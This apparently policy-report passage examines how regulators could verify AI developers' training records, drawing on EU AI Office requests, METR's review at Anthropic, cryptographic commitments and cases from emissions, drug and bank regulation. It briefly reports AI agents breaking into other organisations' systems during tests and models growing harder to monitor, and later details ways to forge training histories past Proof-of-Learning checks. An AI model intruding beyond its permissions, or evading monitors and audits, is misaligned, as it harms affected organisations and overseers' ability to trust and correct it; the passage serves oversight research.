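The requests themselves are not public, so what outsiders know comes from officials, journalists and lawyers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that they carried the title "Simple request for information" and were less simple than that suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess risks, report incidents and protect their models. (Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents providers.)

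Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that officials wanted to know how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model. They also asked how much access outside evaluators get, what developers do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright questions went to developers that had not published a training data summary or had not answered informal questions.

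The questions known so far call for descriptions of companies' practices, not compute totals or lists of datasets. An official can't check such descriptions against a hash.

The office has pressed OpenAI and Anthropic harder, because AI agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests in the summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both. According to a summary of that report in Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026), the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, as Uuk describes, the Commission then asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had since changed. It also asked about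 reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Some lawyers argue that these incidents are outside the Act, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the office may also struggle to get training records for models that were never released. The argument matters less for a released model, because its provider must keep documentation of how it was trained.

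### Staff and informants

The AI Office is small for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. Pisonero Hernández, of the news agency Agence Europe, reported that about 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office sent questions about copyright alone to more than 30 companies. It can call on a scientific panel of outside experts, who have each signed a declaration of confidentiality, according to the European Commission.

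The office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models. These may do more than a larger staff would to expose gaps in the records. Officials can't tell from a list of datasets alone that one is missing, but an engineer who prepared the missing dataset could report it.

### METR at Anthropic

METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at the company for eleven weeks up to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

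METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. It also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its main conclusions, and it had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

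Readers can conclude a fair amount from the public part of the argument, which includes scores on Anthropic's version of a general capabilities index. These scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so all of them suggest some acceleration. The 80% share is much harder to assess from outside. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't choose between them without seeing the evidence.

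METR's access also made it possible to compare what Anthropic said in public with what it wrote in private. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public statement left out a doubt that readers would have wanted to know about, though it was not exactly false.

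A report can withhold evidence without visible redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic report from February 2026, notes that the report contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving out the details was appropriate.

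### Redaction under California law

SB 53 requires developers to publish safety documents but lets them redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public records law.

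The developer decides which redactions are necessary, and no outsider routinely reads the full version as METR did. Under the five-year rule, the Attorney General could still demand the full version in an investigation. If the developer had printed a hash of it in the published version, the Attorney General could also confirm that nobody had changed it since publication.

However, a plain hash would be risky for a short redaction. If the only missing item is a compute total to two significant figures, a reader can fill in each of the few hundred plausible values, hash the result, and see which one matches. Adding random characters to the record before hashing, and keeping them secret, prevents this.

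### Opening part of a committed record

A developer can also show a regulator a few entries from a record and keep the rest private. Suppose the developer has a million training files and has published the root of a Merkle tree built over them. To show one file, it hands over the file and 20 neighbouring hashes, one from each level of the tree. At 32 bytes each, the hashes total only 640 bytes.

The lowest of those 20 hashes belongs to the next file in the list, which the developer did not mean to reveal. If that file is a novel from LibGen, anyone with the same copy can hash it and see that the hashes match. To prevent this, the developer adds a different secret string of 32 random bytes to each file before hashing, and reveals the string only for the files it opens. Someone with the same novel would then also have to guess the string, which has 2^256 possible values. The secret string also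 prevents people with a good reason to check, such as the novelist, from doing so themselves, so they have to ask the developer or the regulator.

If the developer chooses which files to open, it will choose ones with good paperwork. The regulator should draw the file numbers at random, after the developer has published the root, and treat any refusal to open a file as a failure. Suppose the developer has labelled 10,000 pirated books, 1% of the files, as licensed. If the regulator draws 300 files and asks for the licence to each, the chance of missing every pirated book is

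0.99^300 ≈ 0.05,

so it has a 95% chance of catching at least one. Rare items are much harder to find. With only 100 pirated books in the million, 300 draws would catch one about 3% of the time, and the regulator would need to open about 30,000 files to get back to 95%.

Random draws can only select files in the tree. If the developer trained on 1,050,000 files and committed to 1,000,000 of them, the regulator could open every committed file without finding any of the other 50,000. To learn about those, it would need a whistleblower, a storage bill or a technical check that ties the committed files to the finished weights.

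### Reading rooms and outside reviewers

A reading room lets officials search everything the developer puts in it and follow up on what they find, without taking copies away. The drawback is that the developer fills the room, as OpenAI did with the one it set up for the newspapers' lawyers. A published root would help here too, because an official could hash the files in the room and confirm that they are the same ones the developer committed to before training. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes each, takes up 60 terabytes, which an official could hash in about 17 hours at 1 gigabyte per second.

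Outside reviewers such as METR bring time and expertise that a small agency lacks. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, and more than 27 person-weeks of work, on one question about the company. Its earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions except in cases it marked, which suggests that redactions need not be severe. But a reviewer invited by the company cannot insist on seeing a document, and a company that dislikes the findings need not invite it again. An expert appointed under Article 92 would not depend on the company's goodwill.

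Random draws expose the least. If somebody leaked the 300 files from the earlier example, 99.97% of the collection would remain secret, whereas a reviewer with broad access may learn the developer's whole method. The three arrangements also work well together, since an appointed expert could confirm the root in a reading room, draw files at random and take away only the results. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle remove the need to show any records.

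### Leaks and secret evidence

Developers have good reason to worry about handing records to a regulator. A competitor that learned how a company filters and mixes its data could copy the method, and the disclosure could not be undone. An office that collected such records from 30 companies would also be an attractive target for hackers. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency, which has long guarded drug companies' secrets, disclosed that hackers had broken in. Documents about COVID-19 vaccines later appeared online, and the agency found that some had been altered. These risks strongly favor inspecting records where they are and copying as little as possible, but they do little to justify refusing inspection.

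Critics object that secret evidence only changes whom the public has to trust. Brinsa complains that readers of METR's assessment got "the verdict without the evidence". The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the redactions but accepts the main conclusions. Accepting them is reasonable only if METR is competent and honest.

The same problem has already come up in Brussels. Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed them of the summer's incidents before the public heard, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext. But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The contacts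 were confidential, so outsiders can't check whether OpenAI told the Commission before it published the post.

Trusting a regulator is still better than trusting the developer, because officials do not profit from a low compute figure or a clean list of datasets. But they may be reluctant to admit that they missed something, so they could reduce the need for trust by publishing how they checked. The AI Office could announce the root, the number of files it drew and the number that failed, without revealing any of the files. It could choose the files using numbers from a public lottery held after the developer published the root, so that anyone could confirm that neither side had picked them.

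## Self-reported records in emissions, drug and bank regulation

Regulators of cars, factories, medicines and banks have relied on companies' own records for decades. In all four industries, outsiders later found ways to check those records against independent evidence, and some could measure the misreporting.

### Volkswagen's second calibration

To sell a car model in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that the model meets emission limits. The manufacturer normally tests the car itself, on rollers in a laboratory, and the EPA repeats some of the tests.

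From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise an emissions test from signs such as a steering wheel that hardly moved. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the emission controls fully on only during testing. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reported that about 482,000 of the cars were in the United States.

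The laboratory results were accurate, because the cars did run cleanly on the rollers. But the results failed the identity test, because the cars behaved differently when customers drove them. An AI provider would be doing much the same if it used the declared model only to answer an auditor's questions.

Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable emissions-measuring equipment. Two Volkswagens emitted 5 to 35 times the permitted nitrogen oxides, depending on the car and the route, while a BMW mostly stayed within the limit. The researchers needed no access to Volkswagen's software or files.

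Volkswagen at first blamed technical faults and recalled cars to fix them, but California's air regulator tested the repaired cars and still found high emissions. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that in September 2015, after the EPA and the California regulator demanded an explanation, the company admitted that three generations of its cars had a second calibration for certification tests. The regulators had made clear that they would not approve the next year's diesel models without an answer. In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

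The EPA wrote to all manufacturers to say it would add tests designed to look for software that recognises a standard emissions test, according to Vehicle Service Pros' *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* (2015). Such software is much less useful if the regulator also runs tests the manufacturer cannot predict.

### Environmental auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire an environmental auditor every year. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there that tested whether a regulator could make these auditors more honest.

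Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and wastewater, and reported to the state's pollution board. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose over a false report, and could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000 rupees to do. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, so some auditors evidently skipped the measurements.

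The researchers worked with the pollution board and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. In the control group, 240 plants carried on as before. For the other 233, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
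- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. These were the back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also took readings at control plants without warning the auditors. The legal limit for soot and dust from boilers was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and auditors in the control group reported that 93% of plants met it. They reported readings between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The colleges found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

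Under the new arrangements, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%. Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working in both groups at the same time reported more violations at the plants with the new rules, so it is unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest firms. Average pollution at these plants fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely readings vary), mainly because the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, cleaned up their wastewater.

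Because the experiment tested the four changes as a package, it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped. Some false reporting continued under the new rules. Auditors reported 39% of boiler readings as just under the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

The reform also did not reduce the number of missing reports. In each of the two years, about 30% of the plants under the new rules submitted no audit, much the same as before the experiment. Some had closed or argued that the rules did not apply to them, but others risked the penalty, which could include losing their water and electricity.

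### Original records in drug laboratories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates drug companies' records as well as their products. Manufacturers must keep the complete data from every laboratory test, including tests that a product failed, and record each step as they perform it. The FDA wants records to be attributable to a particular person, legible, contemporaneous, original (or a true copy) and accurate, criteria that inspectors shorten to ALCOA. Software for electronic records must also keep an audit trail, a time-stamped history of who created, changed or deleted each entry, and a correction must not hide the earlier entry.

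These rules matter because a company can make a false report by leaving out true results. According to *FDA Warning Letter to Sun Pharma Finds Trash Bags*, published by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, inspectors at the Indian company Sun Pharma found 5,301 deleted chromatograms (instrument traces of what a sample contains) on one laboratory computer. Many came from "trial" tests, which employees had often run on batches outside the official record. Someone who read only the official results would not have known about the trials.

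### The refrigerators at Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy Laboratories, an Indian company, was one of the largest foreign suppliers of generic drugs to the United States. In August 2005 the FDA received information suggesting fraud at two of its plants, according to the agency's *Transcript of Media Briefing on Ranbaxy Labs* (2008). Business Standard reported that Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy director in charge of research information, had uncovered the practices.

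Inspectors visited one of the plants, Paonta Sahib, in February 2006 and found hundreds of samples in refrigerators. Ranbaxy was using many of them for stability tests, which show how long a drug lasts. In these tests, a company keeps samples at a fixed temperature and humidity and tests them at intervals, such as after three, six and nine months. Drugs generally deteriorate more slowly in the cold, so refrigeration could make the shelf life look longer than it was. Ranbaxy had not told the FDA about the refrigerators, and the plant's logbooks did not list the samples in them. Ranbaxy later estimated that samples had spent between 2 and 201 days in the refrigerators.

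FDA (2009), a letter to Ranbaxy's chief executive, describes many other false records:

- Ranbaxy had performed some tests months after the dates it reported, and had sometimes done the three-, six- and nine-month tests on the same day or within a few days.
- When it checked 171 reports on refrigerated samples, it had to correct the dates in every one. It also found 122 cases in which a report gave a different result from the raw data.
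- After it sent the FDA corrected dates for two drugs, it continued to use the false dates in its annual reports.
- It submitted two sets of "corrected" reports on the same batches of simvastatin, a cholesterol drug. Only one set mentioned refrigeration, and some dates and results differed. Three employees had approved each set.
- Employees' signatures or initials appeared in manufacturing records for days when those employees were not at the plant.

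Testing the pills revealed none of this. Between February and May 2006, the FDA analysed samples of many products from the two plants, and all of them met their specifications. In September 2008 it still blocked imports of more than 30 drugs because it no longer trusted the process that produced them. That was reasonable, since a few good samples are weak evidence about other batches. Ranbaxy's US subsidiary later admitted that it learned in January 2003 that a batch of an acne drug had failed a test, and then kept distributing that batch for 13 months.

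Ranbaxy's subsidiary pleaded guilty in May 2013 to seven felonies, four of them for false statements to the FDA. Eban (2013) reported in *Maker of generic Lipitor pleads guilty to selling 'adulterated drugs'* that the company paid $500 million in criminal and civil penalties. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* adds that Thakur received about $48.6 million, roughly a fifth of the federal government's share of the civil settlement. In 2003 and 2005, consultants working for Ranbaxy rather than the FDA had told the company about violations at the plants.

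### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses when borrowers default. Under the international rules of 1988, known as Basel I, a bank needed capital worth 8% of an ordinary loan to a company, however safe the company was. Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, let banks use their own models to estimate the probability that each borrower would default within a year. The bank enters its estimate into a formula set by regulators, and a lower estimate reduces the capital it needs.

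A small change in a bank's estimate of default probability can substantially change how much capital it must hold. Suppose a bank lends €100 million to a large company for two and a half years, and would lose 45% of the loan if the company defaulted. The formula requires about €7.4 million of capital if the estimated default probability is 1%, but about €5.6 million if it is 0.5%. Supervisors must approve each model in advance, and German banks must compare their estimates with actual defaults every year.

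Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2015), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, examined how well this worked in Germany from 2008 to 2012. In their data, 45 of the 1,603 banks adopted the new approach, but those banks held about half of the loans. They switched one loan portfolio at a time, so for several years each bank had some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own estimates and others whose requirements followed the old fixed rules. Each bank estimated default probabilities for both groups.

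| Loans at the 45 banks | Capital based on the bank's estimate | Capital under fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, by year | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.9% | 7.7% |

The banks reported lower risk for the loans that turned out to default more often. They also charged more interest on those loans, which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk.

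The two groups of loans might have differed in other ways, since the banks did not choose portfolios at random. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that had borrowed from two of the banks, one under each set of rules. The bank whose capital depended on its estimate reported a lower probability of default for the same company in the same year. The difference was largest for the safest borrowers, where slightly lowering the estimate reduces required capital the most. *The limits of model-based regulation*, the version published in the *Journal of Finance* (2022), concludes that banks systematically underreported risk, especially those with more to gain.

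Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, similarly found that in the United States, banks with less capital reported lower default probabilities for the same borrowers, by as much as 1 percentage point. Several banks often share a large loan, and regulators collect each bank's estimate for the borrower. The study compared these estimates across 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. A difference of 1 percentage point could improve the capital ratio of a typical loan portfolio by up to 33%.

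The pattern persisted when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, so a bank's estimates tended to fall when its own capital did. This makes it less likely that the pattern has an innocent explanation, in which some banks are more optimistic than others and therefore also hold less capital. The bias was also concentrated in loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less.

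They point out that the rules set no specific penalty for a model that performs badly. The European Commission's guidelines on training compute have much the same weakness, since they accept any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. Like a bank that is short of capital, a developer whose true total is just above 10^25 FLOP benefits from a slightly lower estimate, which would take it under the threshold and spare it the extra duties. Bank supervisors can later compare a bank's estimates with actual defaults, but nothing that happens after a training run will reveal how much compute it used.

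### Signatures and audit inspections after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. The Act requires a public company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its annual and quarterly reports. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

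The threat is weaker in practice, because prosecutors must prove what the executive knew. At the healthcare company HealthSouth, all five former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a fraud that inflated earnings by billions of dollars. But in 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the first chief executive charged under the new certification rule, after his lawyers argued that his subordinates had deceived him.

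Similarly, when a drug company wants to replace an application that contained fraudulent data, the FDA asks the company's chief executive or most responsible official to sign a certification that the new application is true.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees audit firms and can inspect their work and fine them. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Duflo and colleagues note that three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, had supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

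Inspections of this kind depend on secrecy. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty, partly because staff had obtained stolen lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and had altered their past work. If the firm had given an outsider a hash of each audit file when it finished the audit, the inspectors could have detected the changes. They would still have needed to keep their plans secret, because the firm could otherwise have taken more care over only the audits it knew would be inspected.

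### What an inspector can still measure

Regulators can retest a car on the road with better equipment, and they can usually measure a factory's pollution again after an audit because the factory is still running. An inspector cannot observe a training run after it has ended and the chips have moved on to other work. The inspector can still count the parameters in the weights, the chips in the data centre and, if the developer kept the dataset, the tokens in it. But the inspector cannot measure how many times the developer trained on that dataset, how long the chips ran, or how much synthetic text the developer generated and threw away.

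Back-checks are considerably weaker when the second auditor of a finished training run looks only at the developer's log. In Gujarat, the colleges doing the back-checks measured the pollution again instead of rereading the auditor's report. If a developer's log is false, two auditors who rely on it will reach the same wrong total. The second auditor might find that the first was careless or corrupt, but would not find that the log was false.

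An unannounced visit during the run would be much more like a factory visit. Suppose again that a developer trains for 90 days but logs only the first 25. An inspector who arrives on a random day of the run has a 72% chance (65 in 90) of finding the chips busy after the supposed end date. The developer could claim that the chips were running a different job. To test this, the inspector could secure a copy of the latest checkpoint and later use a fingerprint to check whether the released model descends from it. The EU's AI Office would probably need the developer's consent or a change in the law to make such visits.

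Gujarat's regulator could also have become suspicious from the paperwork alone, because so many readings were just under the limit. A cluster of compute estimates just under 10^25 FLOP would warrant similar scrutiny, but the Commission cannot see one because providers do not have to submit estimates below the threshold. Such a cluster would not prove dishonesty, because developers can legitimately plan smaller runs to avoid the extra duties. In Gujarat, only the back-checks ruled out an innocent explanation.

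### Which remedies carry over

| Remedy | Evidence from other industries | Where it would help with training records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors, paid from a common fund | Part of the package that cut false reports by about 80% in Gujarat | Any record that an auditor can inspect | Few qualified auditors are independent of the developers |
| Unannounced back-checks | Part of the same package, and similar to the road tests of Volkswagens | Datasets, weights, chips and runs in progress | Little is left to measure after a run |
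| Original records with audit trails | Exposed deleted tests at Sun Pharma | Training logs, checkpoints and failed runs | Developers can omit work from the start |
| Personal certification | Mixed results under Sarbanes-Oxley | Compute totals and lists of datasets | Prosecutors must prove what the signatory knew |
| Rewards for whistleblowers | Thakur received $48.6 million | Missing runs and datasets | EU and Californian rules protect informants but do not pay them |
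| Comparison with later outcomes | Exposed low risk estimates at German banks | Very little | No later event reveals the compute or data used |

Assigning auditors at random would be the easiest improvement to write into law. Under the Illinois audit requirement, developers will hire their own auditors, as factories did in Gujarat. The state could instead collect a fee from each developer and choose the auditor. But Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and far fewer groups could audit a frontier training run. Many of the people with the right skills have worked for a developer or hope to. With only two or three qualified auditors, a developer can expect to get the same one again soon, and an auditor may still want to please a future client or employer.

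A personal signature would be most useful for entries that depend on someone's judgement. Under the EU guidelines, compute for a failed experiment does not count towards the total, so labelling a single run a failed experiment can keep a model below the threshold. An engineer who had to sign that the experiment failed would have a reason to refuse a false label. Executives should also certify that the record lists every run and every dataset that contributed to the model. Without that certification, a developer could omit runs or datasets, and prosecutors might struggle to find a false statement in the record.

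Rewards for informants would help with omissions too, but lawmakers would need to create them. Thakur received his share under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf over false claims for public money. The Act applied because government health programmes had paid for Ranbaxy's drugs, but a developer that understates its compute total does not usually take government money by doing so.

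The drug industry's rules on original records suit AI training well, because software already writes most of the logs. Developers should have to keep records of failed and abandoned runs, even if they can leave those runs out of the compute total. Outside time stamps would make the logs harder to rewrite. If Ranbaxy had sent a hash of every test result to an independent register on the day of the test, the hashes of its three-, six- and nine-month results would sometimes have arrived in the same week. The register would not have revealed the refrigerators, which inspectors found by visiting the plant.

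A register of daily checkpoints would also make it harder to hide part of a training run. The developer that trained for 90 days could not stop registering hashes on day 25, because the weights it released would then be missing from the register. But it could wait until day 66, register a file of random weights as if training had just begun, and then register its real checkpoints for the last 25 days. Every date in the register would be correct, so an inspector would have to open the first two checkpoints and test whether one day of training could turn the first into the second, which in fact took more than two months to train.

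## Checking a training record by re-running parts of it

A verifier can check whether one checkpoint led to the next by loading the earlier one, training it on the data listed in the log, and comparing the result with the later one. Doing this for every checkpoint would take as much computation as the original run, and a government that did it routinely would need as much computing power as all the developers it audits. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to detect false records by repeating only a small part of a run.

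### Proof-of-Learning

Most of this work builds on a scheme that Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) published in *Proof-of-Learning*. They mainly wanted to settle disputes over stolen models. A thief who copies the finished weights does not have the earlier checkpoints from training, so the real owner can support its claim by producing those checkpoints.

During training, the developer saves checkpoints, for example every 100 steps. It also records which examples it used in each step, fingerprints of those examples, and the settings. The verifier then does the following:

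1. It checks that the starting weights look like random numbers from the declared distribution. A developer that started from an existing model needs a proof for that model too.
2. It picks some pairs of consecutive checkpoints.
3. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint and repeats the recorded steps on the recorded examples.
4. It measures the distance between its own result and the later checkpoint, and accepts the pair if the distance is below a fixed tolerance.

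The verifier needs a tolerance because different chips give slightly different results for the same step. Jia and colleagues suggested saving work by repeating only the few largest updates in each epoch (a pass through the whole dataset), since they expected forged records to contain big jumps. They argued that a thief who tried to work backwards from the finished weights would need at least as much computation as the owner used in training.

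Much like the thief, a developer that understates its compute has the finished weights and needs a short, believable training history for them.

### Cheap forgeries

Five months later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021) showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that a thief could forge such a history with less computation than training takes. The thief draws starting weights from the right distribution but rearranges them, putting the largest number where the finished model has its largest weight, and so on down to the smallest. These weights pass the statistical check and are already fairly close to the finished ones. The thief then invents checkpoints between the two, so close together that each is within the tolerance of the next. Finally, the thief alters the training images, too slightly for a person to notice, so that training on them hardly changes the weights. When the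 verifier repeats the steps from one checkpoint, the weights stay close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

Zhang and colleagues tested forged training records for small image classifiers. For one classifier, honest training took 78,000 steps, but a forgery with just over 1,000 steps passed the check. Each forged step took about 31 times as much work as an honest one, so the whole forgery took roughly 40% as much work as honest training.

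All seven inventors of Proof-of-Learning later co-wrote *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), which broke the scheme more thoroughly. The paper shows that Zhang's forgery fails if the verifier requires checkpoints ten times as often and tightens the tolerance to match, but it also presents two attacks that need less computation.

In one attack, the forger declares a tiny learning rate, the setting that controls how far each step moves the weights. No step then moves the model noticeably, whatever the data, so the forger doesn't have to alter any images and needs almost no computation. In the other, the forger exploits the rule for choosing which updates to check. It does a few genuine stretches of training in each epoch with a high learning rate, which makes them the largest updates, and invents the rest. A verifier that checks only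 the five largest updates therefore sees only genuine ones.

The verifier can address both weaknesses by choosing updates at random and judging the error relative to how far the weights moved. With the tiny learning rate, the verifier's re-run barely changes the weights, while the recorded weights change much more from one checkpoint to the next, so the error is about as large as the recorded change. Fang and colleagues reported that a relative tolerance stopped every attack known at the time. They could not prove that it would stop new ones, and concluded that a proof would require a better theory of how training behaves. Two years later, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed a version that resists forgery as an open problem.

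### Proof-of-Training-Data

Proof-of-Learning only has to stop forgeries that take less computation than training. A developer hiding its use of pirated books might be willing to use more than that. Choi and colleagues therefore set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, under which no feasible amount of computation should let a developer pass off a false dataset as the one behind its weights. They offer tests that work towards this goal but do not prove that the tests achieve it.

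The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in training order, the code, the settings and the checkpoints. The developer must also derive the run's random seed from the data by hashing every example, joining the hashes to a short random number of its own, and hashing the result. A public program turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data, so changing one letter in one document changes both completely. This blocks the earlier forgeries, because the developer can't rearrange the starting weights. It also can't tailor an example to steer the model, because it has to fix all the examples before it knows what the weights will be when the model trains on each one.

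Re-training is the most reliable test, but the verifier can afford it for only a few segments (the stretches between checkpoints). Choi and colleagues add two cheap tests that it can apply to all of them. One looks for segments in which the weights changed unusually far. The other relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text slightly better just after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define

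M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d,

where the loss is the model's prediction error, and the held-out text is a part of the dataset that the developer must leave out of training. If the loss is 3.20 on held-out text and 3.15 on the example, M is 0.05. M should peak at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fade. If it doesn't rise there, the developer probably skipped the data or invented the checkpoint.

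The new tests take about 1.3% of the original run's compute when they use 1% of the data. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 4.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

In the main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million weights, for 18,000 steps on 8.8 billion tokens. They saved 18 checkpoints and simulated several kinds of cheating.

| What the dishonest developer did | Result |
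|---|---|
| Joined the beginning of one run to the end of another | Caught: the weights jumped at the join, and later checkpoints showed no memory of the earlier data |
| Hid the jump with invented checkpoints part of the way between the two runs | Caught by the memory test |
| Skipped 5%, 50% or 95% of the data it claimed for a segment | Flagged by the memory test, for re-training to confirm |
| Secretly added data to one segment, either 50% more of the same kind of text or 5% more in the form of computer code | Missed by the memory test, but the weights changed unusually far, and re-training exposed the difference |

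The memory effect also appeared in three models from the public Pythia family, with 70 million to 1 billion weights. It was clearer in the larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training as the learning rate fell.

The memory test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which texts to try. A developer that adds a modest amount of data to a few segments would probably escape the other tests too. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations or backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers). The method also misses small direct edits to the weights, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates much of that data during training and the developer cannot specify it in advance. California's SB 53 counts the compute for reinforcement learning towards its threshold,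 so a verifier could confirm only part of the legal total with this method.

### How many segments to re-run

If a fraction f of the segments is false and the verifier re-runs k of them, chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one false segment is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

With f = 1% and k = 300, this is about 95%, the same as for the 300 licence checks in the pirated books example. For small f, the verifier needs about 3/f draws to reach 95%. The number of draws hardly depends on the length of the run, so re-running the sampled segments takes the smallest fraction of the training compute when the run is very long and the developer has divided it into many short segments.

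Short segments require a lot of storage. Suppose a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B takes a million steps and each checkpoint is 810 gigabytes.

| Steps per segment | Storage for all checkpoints | Share of the run that 300 draws repeat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 petabytes | 0.03% |
| 100 | 8.1 petabytes | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.81 petabytes | 30% |

The actual storage requirement would be higher, because resuming a run exactly also requires the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight. These can take up four times as much space as the weights. Computation is much less of a problem than storage. With one step per segment, re-running 300 randomly drawn segments takes about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, which 1,000 chips at the speed in the report's first example could do in about eight hours.

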